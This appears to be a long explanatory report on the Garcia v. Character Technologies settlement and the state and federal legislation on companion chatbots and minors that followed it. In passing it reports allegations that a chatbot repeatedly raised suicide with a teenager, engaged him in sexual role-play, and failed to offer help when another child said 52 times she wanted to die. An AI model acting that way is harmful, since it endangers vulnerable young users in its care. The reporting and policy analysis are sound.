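The American Psychological Association, the country's largest organisation of psychologists, does not want lawmakers to wait. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Prinstein, its chief of psychology, argued that decades of research on adolescents have already identified the urgent risks. Adolescents' craving for approval matures years before their self-control, so an endlessly agreeable chatbot appeals to them when they are least able to resist it. He wrote that AI systems designed for adults are "fundamentally inappropriate for youth" and need safeguards suited to young people's development.

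He acknowledged some of the gaps. Several of the papers he cited were preprints or reported preliminary data. He had seen no population figures on how many people use chatbots as therapists, so he relied on what college students had told him. McBain's survey has since filled part of that gap. He also noted that the studies linking companionship with loneliness in adolescents were cross-sectional (they questioned people only once). The source he gave for that link was an unpublished manuscript about young adults. Some studies of adults found that companions relieve loneliness for a while, and others found that they deepen it over time.

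Prinstein worries that chatbots take away teenagers' practice with other people, but research has yet to test properly whether they would otherwise have spent that time with friends or alone watching videos. Until researchers know which is more common, the evidence gives only modest support to keeping all minors away from companion chatbots for the sake of their social development. The case for requiring chatbots to respond properly to a child in crisis does not depend on how teenagers would otherwise spend their time, because researchers have tested those responses directly and found many inadequate.

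## What did the January 2026 settlement end?

On January 7, 2026, Garcia and the defendants told the federal court in Orlando that they had settled, and Judge Conway dismissed and closed the case the same day. The agreement covered Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, who were all the defendants Garcia was still suing. Sewell's father, Sewell Setzer Jr., was also a plaintiff and joined the settlement.

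Duffy reported for CNN, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, that the same defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Law360's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. CHARACTER TECHNOLOGIES, INC* identifies the Texas case as the one Doe had brought as A.F. The other three appear to be suits that families filed on September 15, 2025, the day before Garcia and Doe testified to the Senate. Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* places two of them in Colorado and one in New York. K-12 Dive reported that one of the Colorado families had lost a 13-year-old daughter, Juliana Peralta, to suicide.

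### An unfinished agreement

The court in Orlando closed Garcia's case before the settlement was complete. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, described an agreement "in principle", and the Associated Press (2026) reported that judges still had to approve the settlements. The parties to Garcia's case had 90 days to finalise their settlement or, with good cause, reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

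The 90 days ran out on April 7. On April 10 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida granted the parties' request for more time, according to its June 11 order. That order gives no new deadline and does not mention a final agreement, so it is unclear whether the parties had reached one by then.

Most of the June order concerns a dispute between lawyers. In February an Orlando firm, Newsome Law, claimed a share of whatever the parents received and complained that nobody had told it about the deal, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The firm told the court that one of its salaried lawyers had signed a fee agreement with the parents in February 2025. Its own payroll records showed she worked for a different firm at the time, and it never produced a signed agreement. The court called the firm's statement "demonstrably untrue" and struck the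 claim.

The filings, including those in the fee dispute, disclosed no settlement terms, so the public does not know how much any defendant agreed to pay or whether Character.AI or Google agreed to change a product. The court did not find anyone at fault, because the case settled before a verdict.

### The joint statement

Neither company explained the deal at first. Character.AI declined to comment on January 7, and Google did not respond to the Associated Press. The Social Media Victims Law Center declined to comment to K-12 Dive the following week. Duffy's report and Legal Newsline's include no comment from Garcia.

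About a week after the filing, Character.AI and the law center issued a joint statement describing a "comprehensive settlement in principle" of the families' claims over alleged injuries to minors. They said the families would "continue their education and advocacy efforts" and the company would press the rest of the industry to adopt safety standards like its own. Both sides said they would keep working together "in the months and years to come." Google did not join the statement.

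The statement credited Character.AI with "innovative and decisive steps" on teenage safety over the past year. But in the autumn, Garcia had said that the company's ban on open-ended chats for minors came about three years too late. Her lawyer, Matthew Bergman, had instead praised the ban at the time, saying it was the "only time in 30 years of litigation" that he had seen a company take responsibility in this way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*.

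The statement is a weak public commitment to safety. Character.AI did not name any feature it would add or keep, set a deadline, or agree to outside checks. Garcia's complaint had sought a court order requiring safety measures, which a judge could have enforced with penalties, unlike a general promise to "champion" safety. The ban on open-ended chats went further than the warning about minors that Garcia had requested, but Character.AI adopted it before the settlement, and no published term requires the company or a later owner to keep it.

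Settlements often restrict what the parties may say about the terms or each other. No such clause has been made public in this case, but outsiders can't rule one out because the terms are secret. Garcia could evidently still tell her son's story and lobby for laws. In 2026 she urged members of the Florida House to protect families from AI, and said that Sewell had died "after a prolonged engagement with an AI companion chatbot," according to Citizen Portal. It is less clear whether she may discuss the settlement or evidence that her lawyers saw under court restrictions. Bergman declined to comment when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), but he may have had reasons unrelated to the settlement.

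### What the court never decided

The settlement ended the chance that a jury would decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) lists causation among the questions that settlements leave open. A verdict for Garcia would have rested on Sewell's full chat record, his medical history and witnesses whom both sides could question, which is more evidence than any journalist or researcher has had. It would not have proved that chatbots endanger children in general.

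Garcia might not have reached a jury. After the two sides exchange evidence, a defendant can ask for summary judgment, which lets the judge rule without a trial if the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. Goldman thought Google's position in particular could look quite different at that stage. Google had cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which rejected a claim that Twitter had aided terrorists by letting them use its service. Conway distinguished that case because Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs and sold them only to sophisticated customers. Google might have produced evidence that it had treated the company like any other cloud customer.

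It was also unsettled whether the founders would remain defendants. In August 2025 one of them asked the judge to drop the claims against him because he had never done business in Florida. Garcia's lawyers replied that he had controlled the company so completely that the court should treat him and the company as one. They were still arguing this in December, a month before the settlement. A ruling for Garcia would have encouraged other families to sue executives personally.

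The public also lost its best chance to see Sewell's last messages, which Character.AI had claimed as trade secrets, and the companies' internal documents. Material that one side hands over in a lawsuit usually stays private unless someone files it publicly or shows it to a jury.

The settlement also ended the companies' attempt to get a higher court to rule on free speech. After Conway declined in May 2025 to treat the chatbot's output as speech, the defendants asked for permission to appeal immediately. A judge can allow this when a debatable legal question controls the case and an early answer might shorten it, as FIRE explains. Conway refused in July because the case would go forward even if the companies won the appeal, and because deciding the appeal would require examining Garcia's factual allegations, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide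 case* (2025). The companies would normally have had to wait for a final judgment before appealing, and the settlement meant there would not be one.

FIRE had warned that the ruling might stand for years. The trade group NetChoice and its ally Chamber of Progress had argued that, without a national precedent on AI output, legal uncertainty could deter investment and slow new products. The settlement prolonged that uncertainty, but it also spared the industry and Garcia an appeal that either might have lost. Calvert, who believes the First Amendment protects chatbot output, says such protection would defeat most negligence claims unless a family could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement.

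### What other families can still use

Conway's May 2025 order remains persuasive authority after the settlement, meaning other judges may follow it but do not have to. A family suing elsewhere can cite it to argue that an app is a product, and the company can answer that no appeals court has reviewed the order.

The settlement covered particular families' claims. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026) notes that these were individual suits, not a class action, so other families kept their right to sue. The Social Media Victims Law Center said it had settled all the claims it had filed against Character Technologies, but several states were also suing the company, according to Calvert.

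Families' lawyers had already turned to a larger company, OpenAI. In November 2025 the law center and Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits against it and Altman in California. Another firm, Edelson, represents the Raine family and the plaintiff in *First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation*. Both Edelson suits rely partly on strict product liability, so they could lead to rulings on whether a chatbot is a product or a service that delivers speech. Calvert expected more suits because law firms were building practices around deaths linked to chatbots.

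Courts in those cases may also have to consider an objection to strict liability that the settlement did not resolve. JURIST quotes John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who argues that courts see the harm in front of them but not the less visible benefits of AI to other people. If companies must pay even when they were careful, he says, they may hold back systems that do more good than harm. His argument is stronger for a general-purpose chatbot than for a companion app that gave minors sexual role-play, because a court could more easily find a safer version of the app that kept most of its benefits. His argument also does not count against negligence claims.

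### Ed Setzler's plea

When Garcia testified to a Georgia Senate committee in 2025, Republican senator Ed Setzler called her case "an earthquake for this country" and urged her not to accept any settlement. "Every single detail of this needs to be put in front of Americans," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Georgia lawmakers grapple with AI threats to children* (2025).

Setzler had a good argument, because a trial could have shown lawmakers and parents what the companies knew about the danger, when they knew it and what they decided to do. Parents could have used that evidence to judge other apps. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), Doe said she wanted accountability "subject to public scrutiny", but her own case also ended privately.

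A public verdict would also have shown other companies what a child's death might cost them. At the Senate hearing, Senator Durbin had predicted that putting a price on this conduct would change it. A confidential payment costs the company that makes it, but competitors cannot see how much.

That disclosure would have been hard on Garcia and her family. She had already hesitated to sue publicly, and a trial would have exposed more of Sewell's life. The defence would probably have blamed his anxiety, his troubles at school or his home. OpenAI similarly disputes the cause of Adam's death in the Raine case and points to problems he already had. Sewell's younger brothers would also have lived through the publicity.

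She could have gone through all this and lost. A judge might have dismissed the claims against the founders or Google, a jury might have doubted that the app caused the death, or an appeals court might have ruled that the First Amendment barred her claims. That last ruling would also have hurt other families, because Eleventh Circuit decisions bind federal courts in Florida, Alabama and Setzler's state of Georgia. The companies had reasons to avoid a trial too. Miller (2026), in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, contrasts them with social media companies that chose to fight similar claims and were weeks from going to court.

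Character Technologies' later finances strengthen the case for settling, though Garcia could not have known about them in January. When the company filed for bankruptcy nine months later, it reported between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to CNN. A family with an unpaid verdict would have been one creditor among others. Google could have paid a large judgment, but Garcia would first have had to prove her less direct claims against it.

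A settlement can reconcile some of these interests, for instance by requiring a company to publish internal documents while keeping a child's messages private. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether Garcia asked for that. The children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the outcome as "some small measure of justice" for the families but said "we must not view this settlement as an ending." In Fairplay's *Statement on Google and Character.AI Settlement with Families* (2026), policy counsel Haley Hinkle called on Congress to act instead of waiting for the courts or for more parents to lose children.

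Hinkle's position is fairer to Garcia than Setzler's, because governments can get the facts without asking one family to give up its privacy and risk its claim. Congress can subpoena company records, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how companies test companion chatbots and limit harm to children.

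## What came of her campaigning in the states?

Garcia began lobbying state legislatures well before her case settled. California passed a law she had testified for, though lawmakers weakened it after she spoke. In Florida, her home state, the Senate twice passed a bill she supported, but the House never voted on it.

### California's SB 243

Garcia testified in California three times in 2025, according to CalMatters' *Megan Garcia*, a record of her appearances. Two of the hearings, on April 8 and July 8, concerned SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots by Senator Steve Padilla, a San Diego Democrat. In his written case for the bill, Padilla cited the death of a Florida teenager who had become attached to a chatbot, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025).

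In July, Garcia gave a California Assembly committee much the same account of her son's chats that she later gave the U.S. Senate. She said that if a law like SB 243, with its suicide protocols, had been in force, "he might still be alive today." The Transparency Coalition's *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243* (2025) quotes her remarks at length.

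Nobody can test that belief. Barron found that a different character had suggested a hotline in Sewell's chats, which counts against it. But SB 243 would have made such referrals routine, including from the Daenerys character he trusted most, and that might have helped.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) applies to any operator that makes a companion chatbot platform available in the state. Operators must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and publish its details. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled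 into thinking it is.

An operator that knows a user is a minor has further duties. It must tell the user that they are talking to an AI, and at least every three hours it must repeat this and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct." Much of the written role-play that Garcia's lawyers complained about could fall outside that rule, because it contained no images and a love scene can be written without telling the user to engage in sexual conduct.

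Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, lawyers' fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Complying with the law does not release a company from its other legal duties, so a family could still bring a product-liability claim like Garcia's.

### Why some child-safety groups turned against it

Garcia had testified for a tougher bill than the one Newsom signed. According to the California Assembly, the July version required regular independent third-party audits and a public summary of the results. It also required operators to report how often a chatbot brought up suicide with a user.

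On September 4, lawmakers removed the audit requirement from the bill. The enacted law requires operators to report annually from July 2027, but the only count they must include is the number of crisis referrals they issued. A high number could mean that a chatbot identifies most users in danger, or that it attracts many of them. A figure dropped from the bill would have come closer to measuring what Garcia alleged in court, that the chatbot itself kept returning to the subject of suicide.

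Three days after the amendments, Tech Oversight California withdrew its support. Its executive director, Haworth (2025), wrote to Padilla that the changes had left the bill "little more than value signaling" and could give parents a false sense of protection. She objected to the loss of the audits, the long wait for reports, weaker notifications, and what she called the lowest possible bar on sexual content. The state pediatricians' group also withdrew its support, according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025).

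SB 243's duties to minors apply only when the operator has actual knowledge that a user is a minor. Haworth's best point was that companies can easily avoid knowing. A company that asks only for a birth date knows only what the child types, and the law does not require any better form of age assurance.

Her complaint about exemptions is weaker. The law exempts chatbots in video games, but only those that cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex, or hold a conversation on anything outside the game. It would still cover a game character that acted as a teenager's confidant. It exempts smart speakers only if they do not sustain a relationship with the user and are unlikely to provoke an emotional response.

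The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had opposed SB 243. After the changes, it said the bill would make children safer while "not creating an overbroad ban on AI products," CalMatters (2025) reported. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 1.

EFF opposed the bill on free-speech grounds. It argued that the rule on suicide protocols regulates speech by its content, so a court would require precise wording, yet companies could not tell which protocols would be enough to avoid penalties. EFF also objected to a ban on giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, which it said would restrict adults without good evidence that chatbot addiction is a serious problem. The final law omits the ban but keeps the open-ended wording about protocols.

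Tech Oversight and Common Sense Media supported a stricter bill, AB 1064, the subject of Garcia's third California hearing, on April 29. It would have required companies to ensure that companion chatbots met basic safety requirements before offering them to minors. Garcia later asked Congress for a similar measure, testing before release. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign.

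In May 2026, the California Assembly passed AB 2023, which would require a crisis response when a child signals self-harm and would bar manipulative design, according to Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* (2026). On September 10, Newsom signed a set of bills on children's internet use that included limits on chatbot sessions, Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Instead of such limits, SB 243 had only required operators to suggest a break.

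### The Georgia hearing

Garcia also testified to a Georgia Senate committee in 2025, where Ed Setzler urged her not to settle. According to Courthouse News, her lawyer, Meetali Jain, asked Georgia to define AI systems as products, limit the length of conversations, ban the collection of data on users under 18, and stop chatbots from offering professional services without a licence. Jain also proposed a "safety-oriented memory" that would let a chatbot recognise a worrying pattern and respond to it. This is in tension with her proposed ban on collecting minors' data, but it is more workable than the ban on storing mental-health information that Garcia proposed in her written answers to the U.S. Senate.

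### Florida's "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights"

On December 15, 2025, Garcia and Sewell's father joined Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, at a roundtable in South Florida, where he was promoting a package of AI rules. Mandi Furniss came to the event from Texas, where her son had just left a psychiatric facility. Garcia said the package would save lives, according to Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis says his AI bill of rights will move forward*.

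DeSantis wanted parents to be able to read a child's conversations with a chatbot, set the hours when the child could use it, and be notified if the child's behaviour was concerning. Companies would have to tell users when they were talking to an AI, and could not offer "licensed" therapy through one. Several of these proposals matched Garcia's complaints about Character.AI, though letting parents read all of a child's conversations went well beyond the alerts she had proposed.

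Senator Tom Leek filed the legislation as SB 482 a week later, and Representative Alex Rizo filed an identical House bill in January. Leek's bill cleared its two Senate committees with no votes against it, as the Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2025) records. The full Senate passed it 35 to 2 on March 4, 2026.

Under the version that passed, a minor could have an account on a companion chatbot platform only with a parent's consent, and the parent would get "certain controls" over the account. The platform would have to remind users to take breaks, and it would have to take reasonable measures to keep harmful material from minors. Under a separate rule, operators of chatbots in general would have to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least once an hour after that, that they were not talking to a human. These terms come from the Florida Senate's *Senate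 Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

This was weaker than the ban on under-18s that Garcia had sought at the Senate hearing, and it relied partly on the parental controls she distrusted. It was closer to her written answers, in which she had accepted parental consent.

Under the consent rule, Garcia would still have learned at least that Sewell wanted to use Character.AI, because the platform would have had to ask her permission. But the rule would have worked only if the platform had recognised him as a minor and checked that the person consenting was his parent.

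### The objections of CCIA and Speaker Perez

CCIA wrote to the Florida Senate on January 9 to oppose SB 482. It argued that the bill's definitions were broad enough to cover customer-service chats, workplace software and educational platforms, which carry very different risks. It also said that the rules on companion chatbots raised concerns about privacy and speech and would push companies towards "blunt, exclusionary design choices." CCIA was already fighting two Florida social media laws in court (Saunders, 2026, *Tech group opposes AI proposal*).

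The first objection was still partly valid after the Senate rewrote the bill. Only bots that employees use inside a business were exempt from the hourly notice, so a shop's customer-service bot would have had to give it. But a line of text saying that a bot is not human is a small burden, and the consent rule applied only to companion platforms. By "exclusionary", CCIA presumably meant that some companies would shut minors out instead of building a system for parental consent. Character.AI had already barred minors from open-ended chats, and Garcia approved.

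The more important opponent was Daniel Perez, the Republican Speaker of the Florida House, who said regulating AI was a job for the federal government. He also had "massive concerns with the state's ability to deal with anything in tech," according to Local 10's *AI bill on child safety stalls in Florida House*. Leek told his own committee, "If your plan is to wait for Congress, God help you." Rizo said his House bill lacked the Speaker's support, and it stalled in a subcommittee.

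Perez's doubt about the state's competence is a reasonable objection to licensing AI models or inspecting their code. It is less convincing against SB 482's rules for children, which mostly required companies to ask a parent, display a notice and offer some settings.

After the Senate vote, Garcia appeared with DeSantis to ask House members to pass the bill and said families were contacting their representatives. Citizen Portal's *Mother urges passage of AI Bill of Rights after teen's death* (2026) covers the event, her best-documented appearance in state politics since the settlement. The regular session ended that month without a House vote.

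### The second refusal

DeSantis tried again in a special session that opened on April 28. Senator Jason Brodeur refiled the legislation as SB 2-D and told colleagues it was the same bill they had voted for the month before. The Senate passed it 37 to 1 that day (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*).

By then Perez had ended its chances. Minutes after opening the House that morning, he announced that members would deal only with redrawing the state's congressional districts, because nobody in the House had filed a bill on AI. He later told reporters that Florida should defer to Washington and pointed to President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. "This is bigger than just one state or one part of the country," he said, according to WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026).

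DeSantis had answered the legal part of that argument in December, saying that only Congress, not a president, can override state law, and that the order left room for rules on child safety. Perez could still prefer a single national standard as a matter of policy. But Congress had not passed one, so his position meant that Florida families would have no such child safety rules in the meantime.

The feud between Perez and DeSantis, which began when Perez became Speaker, probably mattered too. On the same morning, Perez also refused to take up the governor's bill on school vaccines. DeSantis accused House Republicans of serving a "Big Tech cartel." WLRN's report offers no evidence that technology companies decided the outcome, and Perez also broke with DeSantis on issues in which those companies had no stake.

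Erin Grall, a Republican, was the only senator to vote against SB 2-D, which she thought was too weak. She objected that families could not sue under it and that its rules on AI in schools let parents opt out instead of protecting children by default. She argued that the bill would do harm by making people believe the legislature had acted when it had not. Garcia also demanded a right to sue, which California's law provides, so on this point she was backing a weaker bill at home than the one she had helped to pass there.

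Florida still had no such law in early December 2026, but its politics had shifted. In September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products people use to commit crimes (FOX 35 Orlando, *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies*, 2026). Sam Garrison then succeeded Perez as Speaker. Garrison had stood beside Perez at the April news conference, but in November he urged the House to treat the dangers of AI with urgency (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*, 2026). Garcia therefore has a better chance of a House vote in 2027, though DeSantis, the bill's most powerful supporter, leaves office in January.

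### Google and the bills in other states

Legislators across the country introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). With so many bills, campaigners began to care more about what the bills contained than about whether a state acted at all.

Google, which had just settled with Garcia, took an interest in chatbot bills in several states. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but with changes that favoured companies. In September, NPR investigated Google's part in drafting state chatbot bills.

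Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots offered within another service, which could excuse Google and Meta from complying. The bills also limited families' ability to sue, and the most restrictive of them left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general. They also narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a child. Arizona's protections, for example, covered only "an account holder who is a minor", so a child using a chatbot without an account might get none.

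Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its role or the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, said he had seen no model bill and that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with lawmakers. He defended the narrower age rules, arguing that a company cannot verify that someone is a minor without intruding on their privacy.

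Similar wording in six states suggests that someone coordinated the bills, but it does not show who wrote them, since legislators often copy one another. Transformer's evidence shows that Google lobbied for bills that would have suited it, which is lawful and common. The bills' provisions matter more to families than who wrote them. A ban on private suits would stop families from suing as Garcia did and leave enforcement to officials who may not have the staff for it.

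The bills had mixed results. Idaho passed its version in April, and Nebraska enacted a Conversational AI Safety Act the same month through a different bill, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Arizona's bill passed both chambers, but the governor vetoed it, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*. Colorado's bill drew its strongest opposition from a bereaved mother.

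### Cynthia Montoya's objection

Cynthia Montoya is the mother of Juliana Peralta, the 13-year-old whose family had also sued Character.AI. Juliana died in November 2023, less than three months after opening an account. Montoya says Juliana told a chatbot 52 times that she wanted to take her life, and that it never offered help or alerted anyone.

Colorado's HB 1263 seemed to address that failure. It required chatbot operators to refer users who expressed suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, tell minors that they were talking to an AI, and take reasonable measures against sexual content and emotional dependence. Yet Montoya opposed it, telling a House committee on March 26 that "no bill is better than this bill", according to Kiowa County Press' *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn’t do enough to protect kids*. Furniss also testified against it, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill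 Summary for HB26-1263* (2026) shows. The committee approved it by 10 votes to 3.

Montoya was not convinced that the bill would have saved Juliana. In Denver7's *Colorado parents and advocates say the AI chatbot bill doesn't do enough*, she said that it "looks good on paper" but let companies decide which measures were reasonable and technically feasible. Garcia had said almost the opposite about SB 243, although both measures centered on crisis referrals, reminders and limits on sexual content. Neither mother can know whether she is right. A referral might have gotten through to Juliana on one of 52 occasions, or she might have ignored them all.

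Representative Sean Camacho, one of the sponsors, replied that "reasonable measures" is a well-known legal standard, like the duty of landlords to keep homes habitable. He was right that companies would not have the final word, because a court could disagree with them about what is reasonable. The phrase "technically feasible" is a bigger loophole. A company could argue that no filter reliably stops a chatbot from producing sexual messages, and that the law therefore requires little of it. Montoya answered that companies unable to prevent their products from exploiting children "need to keep them off the shelves", according to the Miami Herald's *Colorado Senate approves bill regulating AI chatbots* (2026). Garcia had used the same reasoning when she called for recalls.

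Montoya also feared that the bill would lead parents to believe their children were safe when they were not. Haworth had made this argument in California, and Grall would make it in Florida a month later. The argument depends on parents becoming less watchful because a law exists, and none of the three offered evidence that they do. Their related worry about precedent has more support, because the six bills closely followed Oregon's.

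Other advocates preferred a limited law to none. Healthier Colorado, a health advocacy group, denied that the industry had written the bill. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition testified for it, although he had called the narrow age rules in such bills a "technical loophole". Representative Javier Mabrey, the other House sponsor, suggested that Governor Jared Polis, a technology investor, might veto anything stronger.

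Opposition led to some changes. Senator Kyle Mullica, who represents Montoya's district, invoked Juliana's death and won an amendment requiring chatbots to shut down sexually explicit conversations. Another amendment, on the words "technically feasible", failed. At the March hearing, opponents had also protested that the bill now protected only "minor account holders", which would leave out children who used an adult's account. The final law requires operators to estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods, according to the Colorado General Assembly (2026). This duty is firmer than California's, which applies only when an operator knows a user is a minor.

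The Senate passed the bill 24 to 11 on May 11. Montoya asked Polis to veto it, but he signed it later that month, according to the Miami Herald's *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Polis cannot run again, and Mabrey hopes to pass further rules under a governor who is less hesitant to regulate large technology companies.

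## What did she and other parents seek from Congress?

Garcia wanted Congress to pass a federal law protecting minors from chatbots and to leave states free to make and enforce their own AI laws. These aims can conflict, because many lawmakers who favour a federal AI law want it to replace state laws.

### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI into President Trump's tax and spending package, the "Big, Beautiful Bill". Garcia opposed the ban in a letter to Ashley Moody, a Republican senator from Florida, soon after Judge Conway let her suit proceed that May. She told Moody that the ban would leave millions of families "unprotected from the harms AI poses", according to Harrison Dupré's *Mother of Teen Who Died By Suicide After Interacting with Chatbots*. She also argued that the states' proposals "are not incompatible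 with AI innovation."

Garcia had testified in favor of California's SB 243 that April, and a ban could have blocked the bill. There was no federal law on children and chatbots to take its place.

Supporters of the ban argued that regulation burdens innovation, and often added that the United States must stay ahead of China. That concern has some merit for rules on how companies develop their most advanced models. It is much less relevant to rules requiring companion apps to check a child's age, but the version of the ban Garcia opposed did not distinguish between the two.

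Groups ranging from the Teamsters union to child-safety organisations campaigned against the ban, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Moody voted with the majority, as did almost every other senator, so the vote is little evidence of what Garcia's letter contributed.

### The push for one national rule

By November, Republicans were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Congress did not pass it, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) said California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state.

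The order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Governor DeSantis had made much the same point in Florida.

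No court has decided how far the administration can go. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's general AI law, but in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker one before any judge ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. EPIC answered that the agency has no power to do this either.

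The case for a national rule is stronger than the case for banning state rules without replacing them. A company that offers one chatbot across the country has to follow every state's rules. California requires a reminder to known minors every three hours, the Florida Senate wanted an hourly notice for everyone, and Colorado will require companies to estimate users' ages. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants "a clear federal framework that promotes innovation" and protects Americans from new risks, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

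Keeping track of these rules is a burden for a small developer. But the rules seldom conflict, and a company that sends a reminder every hour also complies with a rule that requires one every three hours. Uniformity matters more for rules on how developers test and audit their largest models, because a developer can hardly train a separate model for each state.

In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have blocked state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The following month they introduced a smaller bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but it would leave in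 place state protections for minors and laws that apply to businesses generally.

Under that wording, SB 243 and product-liability claims like Garcia's would probably survive, but disputes could still arise. For example, if California restored the outside audits that lawmakers cut from SB 243, a company could argue that they were an audit rule for developers, while the state defended them as a protection for minors.

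In November Trahan proposed going further by letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. The proposal would come close to what Garcia had asked for, and it may have a better chance in January, when Democrats take control of the House. At the end of November 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws.

### The GUARD Act and the parents' letter

Garcia also told Senator Britt at the Senate hearing that minors should not have access to chatbots at all. Six weeks later, on October 28, 2025, she spoke at the launch of the GUARD Act, a narrower measure that would require age checks and keep under-18s off companion chatbots. Twenty senators from both parties, including Britt, eventually sponsored the bill.

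Six months later, on April 28, 2026, Senators Cruz and Schatz introduced a rival bill, the CHATBOT Act, which would let minors use chatbots under their parents' supervision. That week Garcia, Matthew and Maria Raine, and Mandi Furniss sent the leaders of the Senate's Judiciary and Commerce committees a letter that hundreds of others also signed. The four parents also planned to attend the Judiciary Committee's vote on the GUARD Act on April 30, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*.

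The parents contrasted the GUARD Act with proposals offering the "bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support," though they did not name the CHATBOT Act. They also objected to bills that put most of the burden on children and parents. Garcia had made the same complaint about parental controls the previous autumn.

The CHATBOT Act's sponsors saw parents' involvement as its main strength. They argued that chatbots can help children learn, do research and be creative, and that the bill would put "parents, not Big Tech, in charge", according to *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill To Protect Kids On AI Chatbot Platforms*, from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz. Families could keep what was useful and restrict the rest, a choice the GUARD Act would not allow for companion chatbots.

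OpenAI's backing of the CHATBOT Act gave the parents' suspicion some support, because the bill would let the company keep its teenage users and would require some controls that ChatGPT already had, such as limits on hours. But OpenAI's backing does not make the bill weak. The bill would also give parents a full record of a child's conversations, whereas OpenAI had said it would share only what was needed to keep a teenager safe.

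The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously. The draft of a House version by Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, is dated April 28 (U.S. House of Representatives, *GUARD Act*, 2026).

### What each bill would do

The committee sent a rewritten GUARD Act to the full Senate on May 11. The table compares that version, printed below the original text in the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), with the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) as introduced.

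| | GUARD Act | CHATBOT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Children under 13 | No companion chatbots | Chatbots only through a family account |
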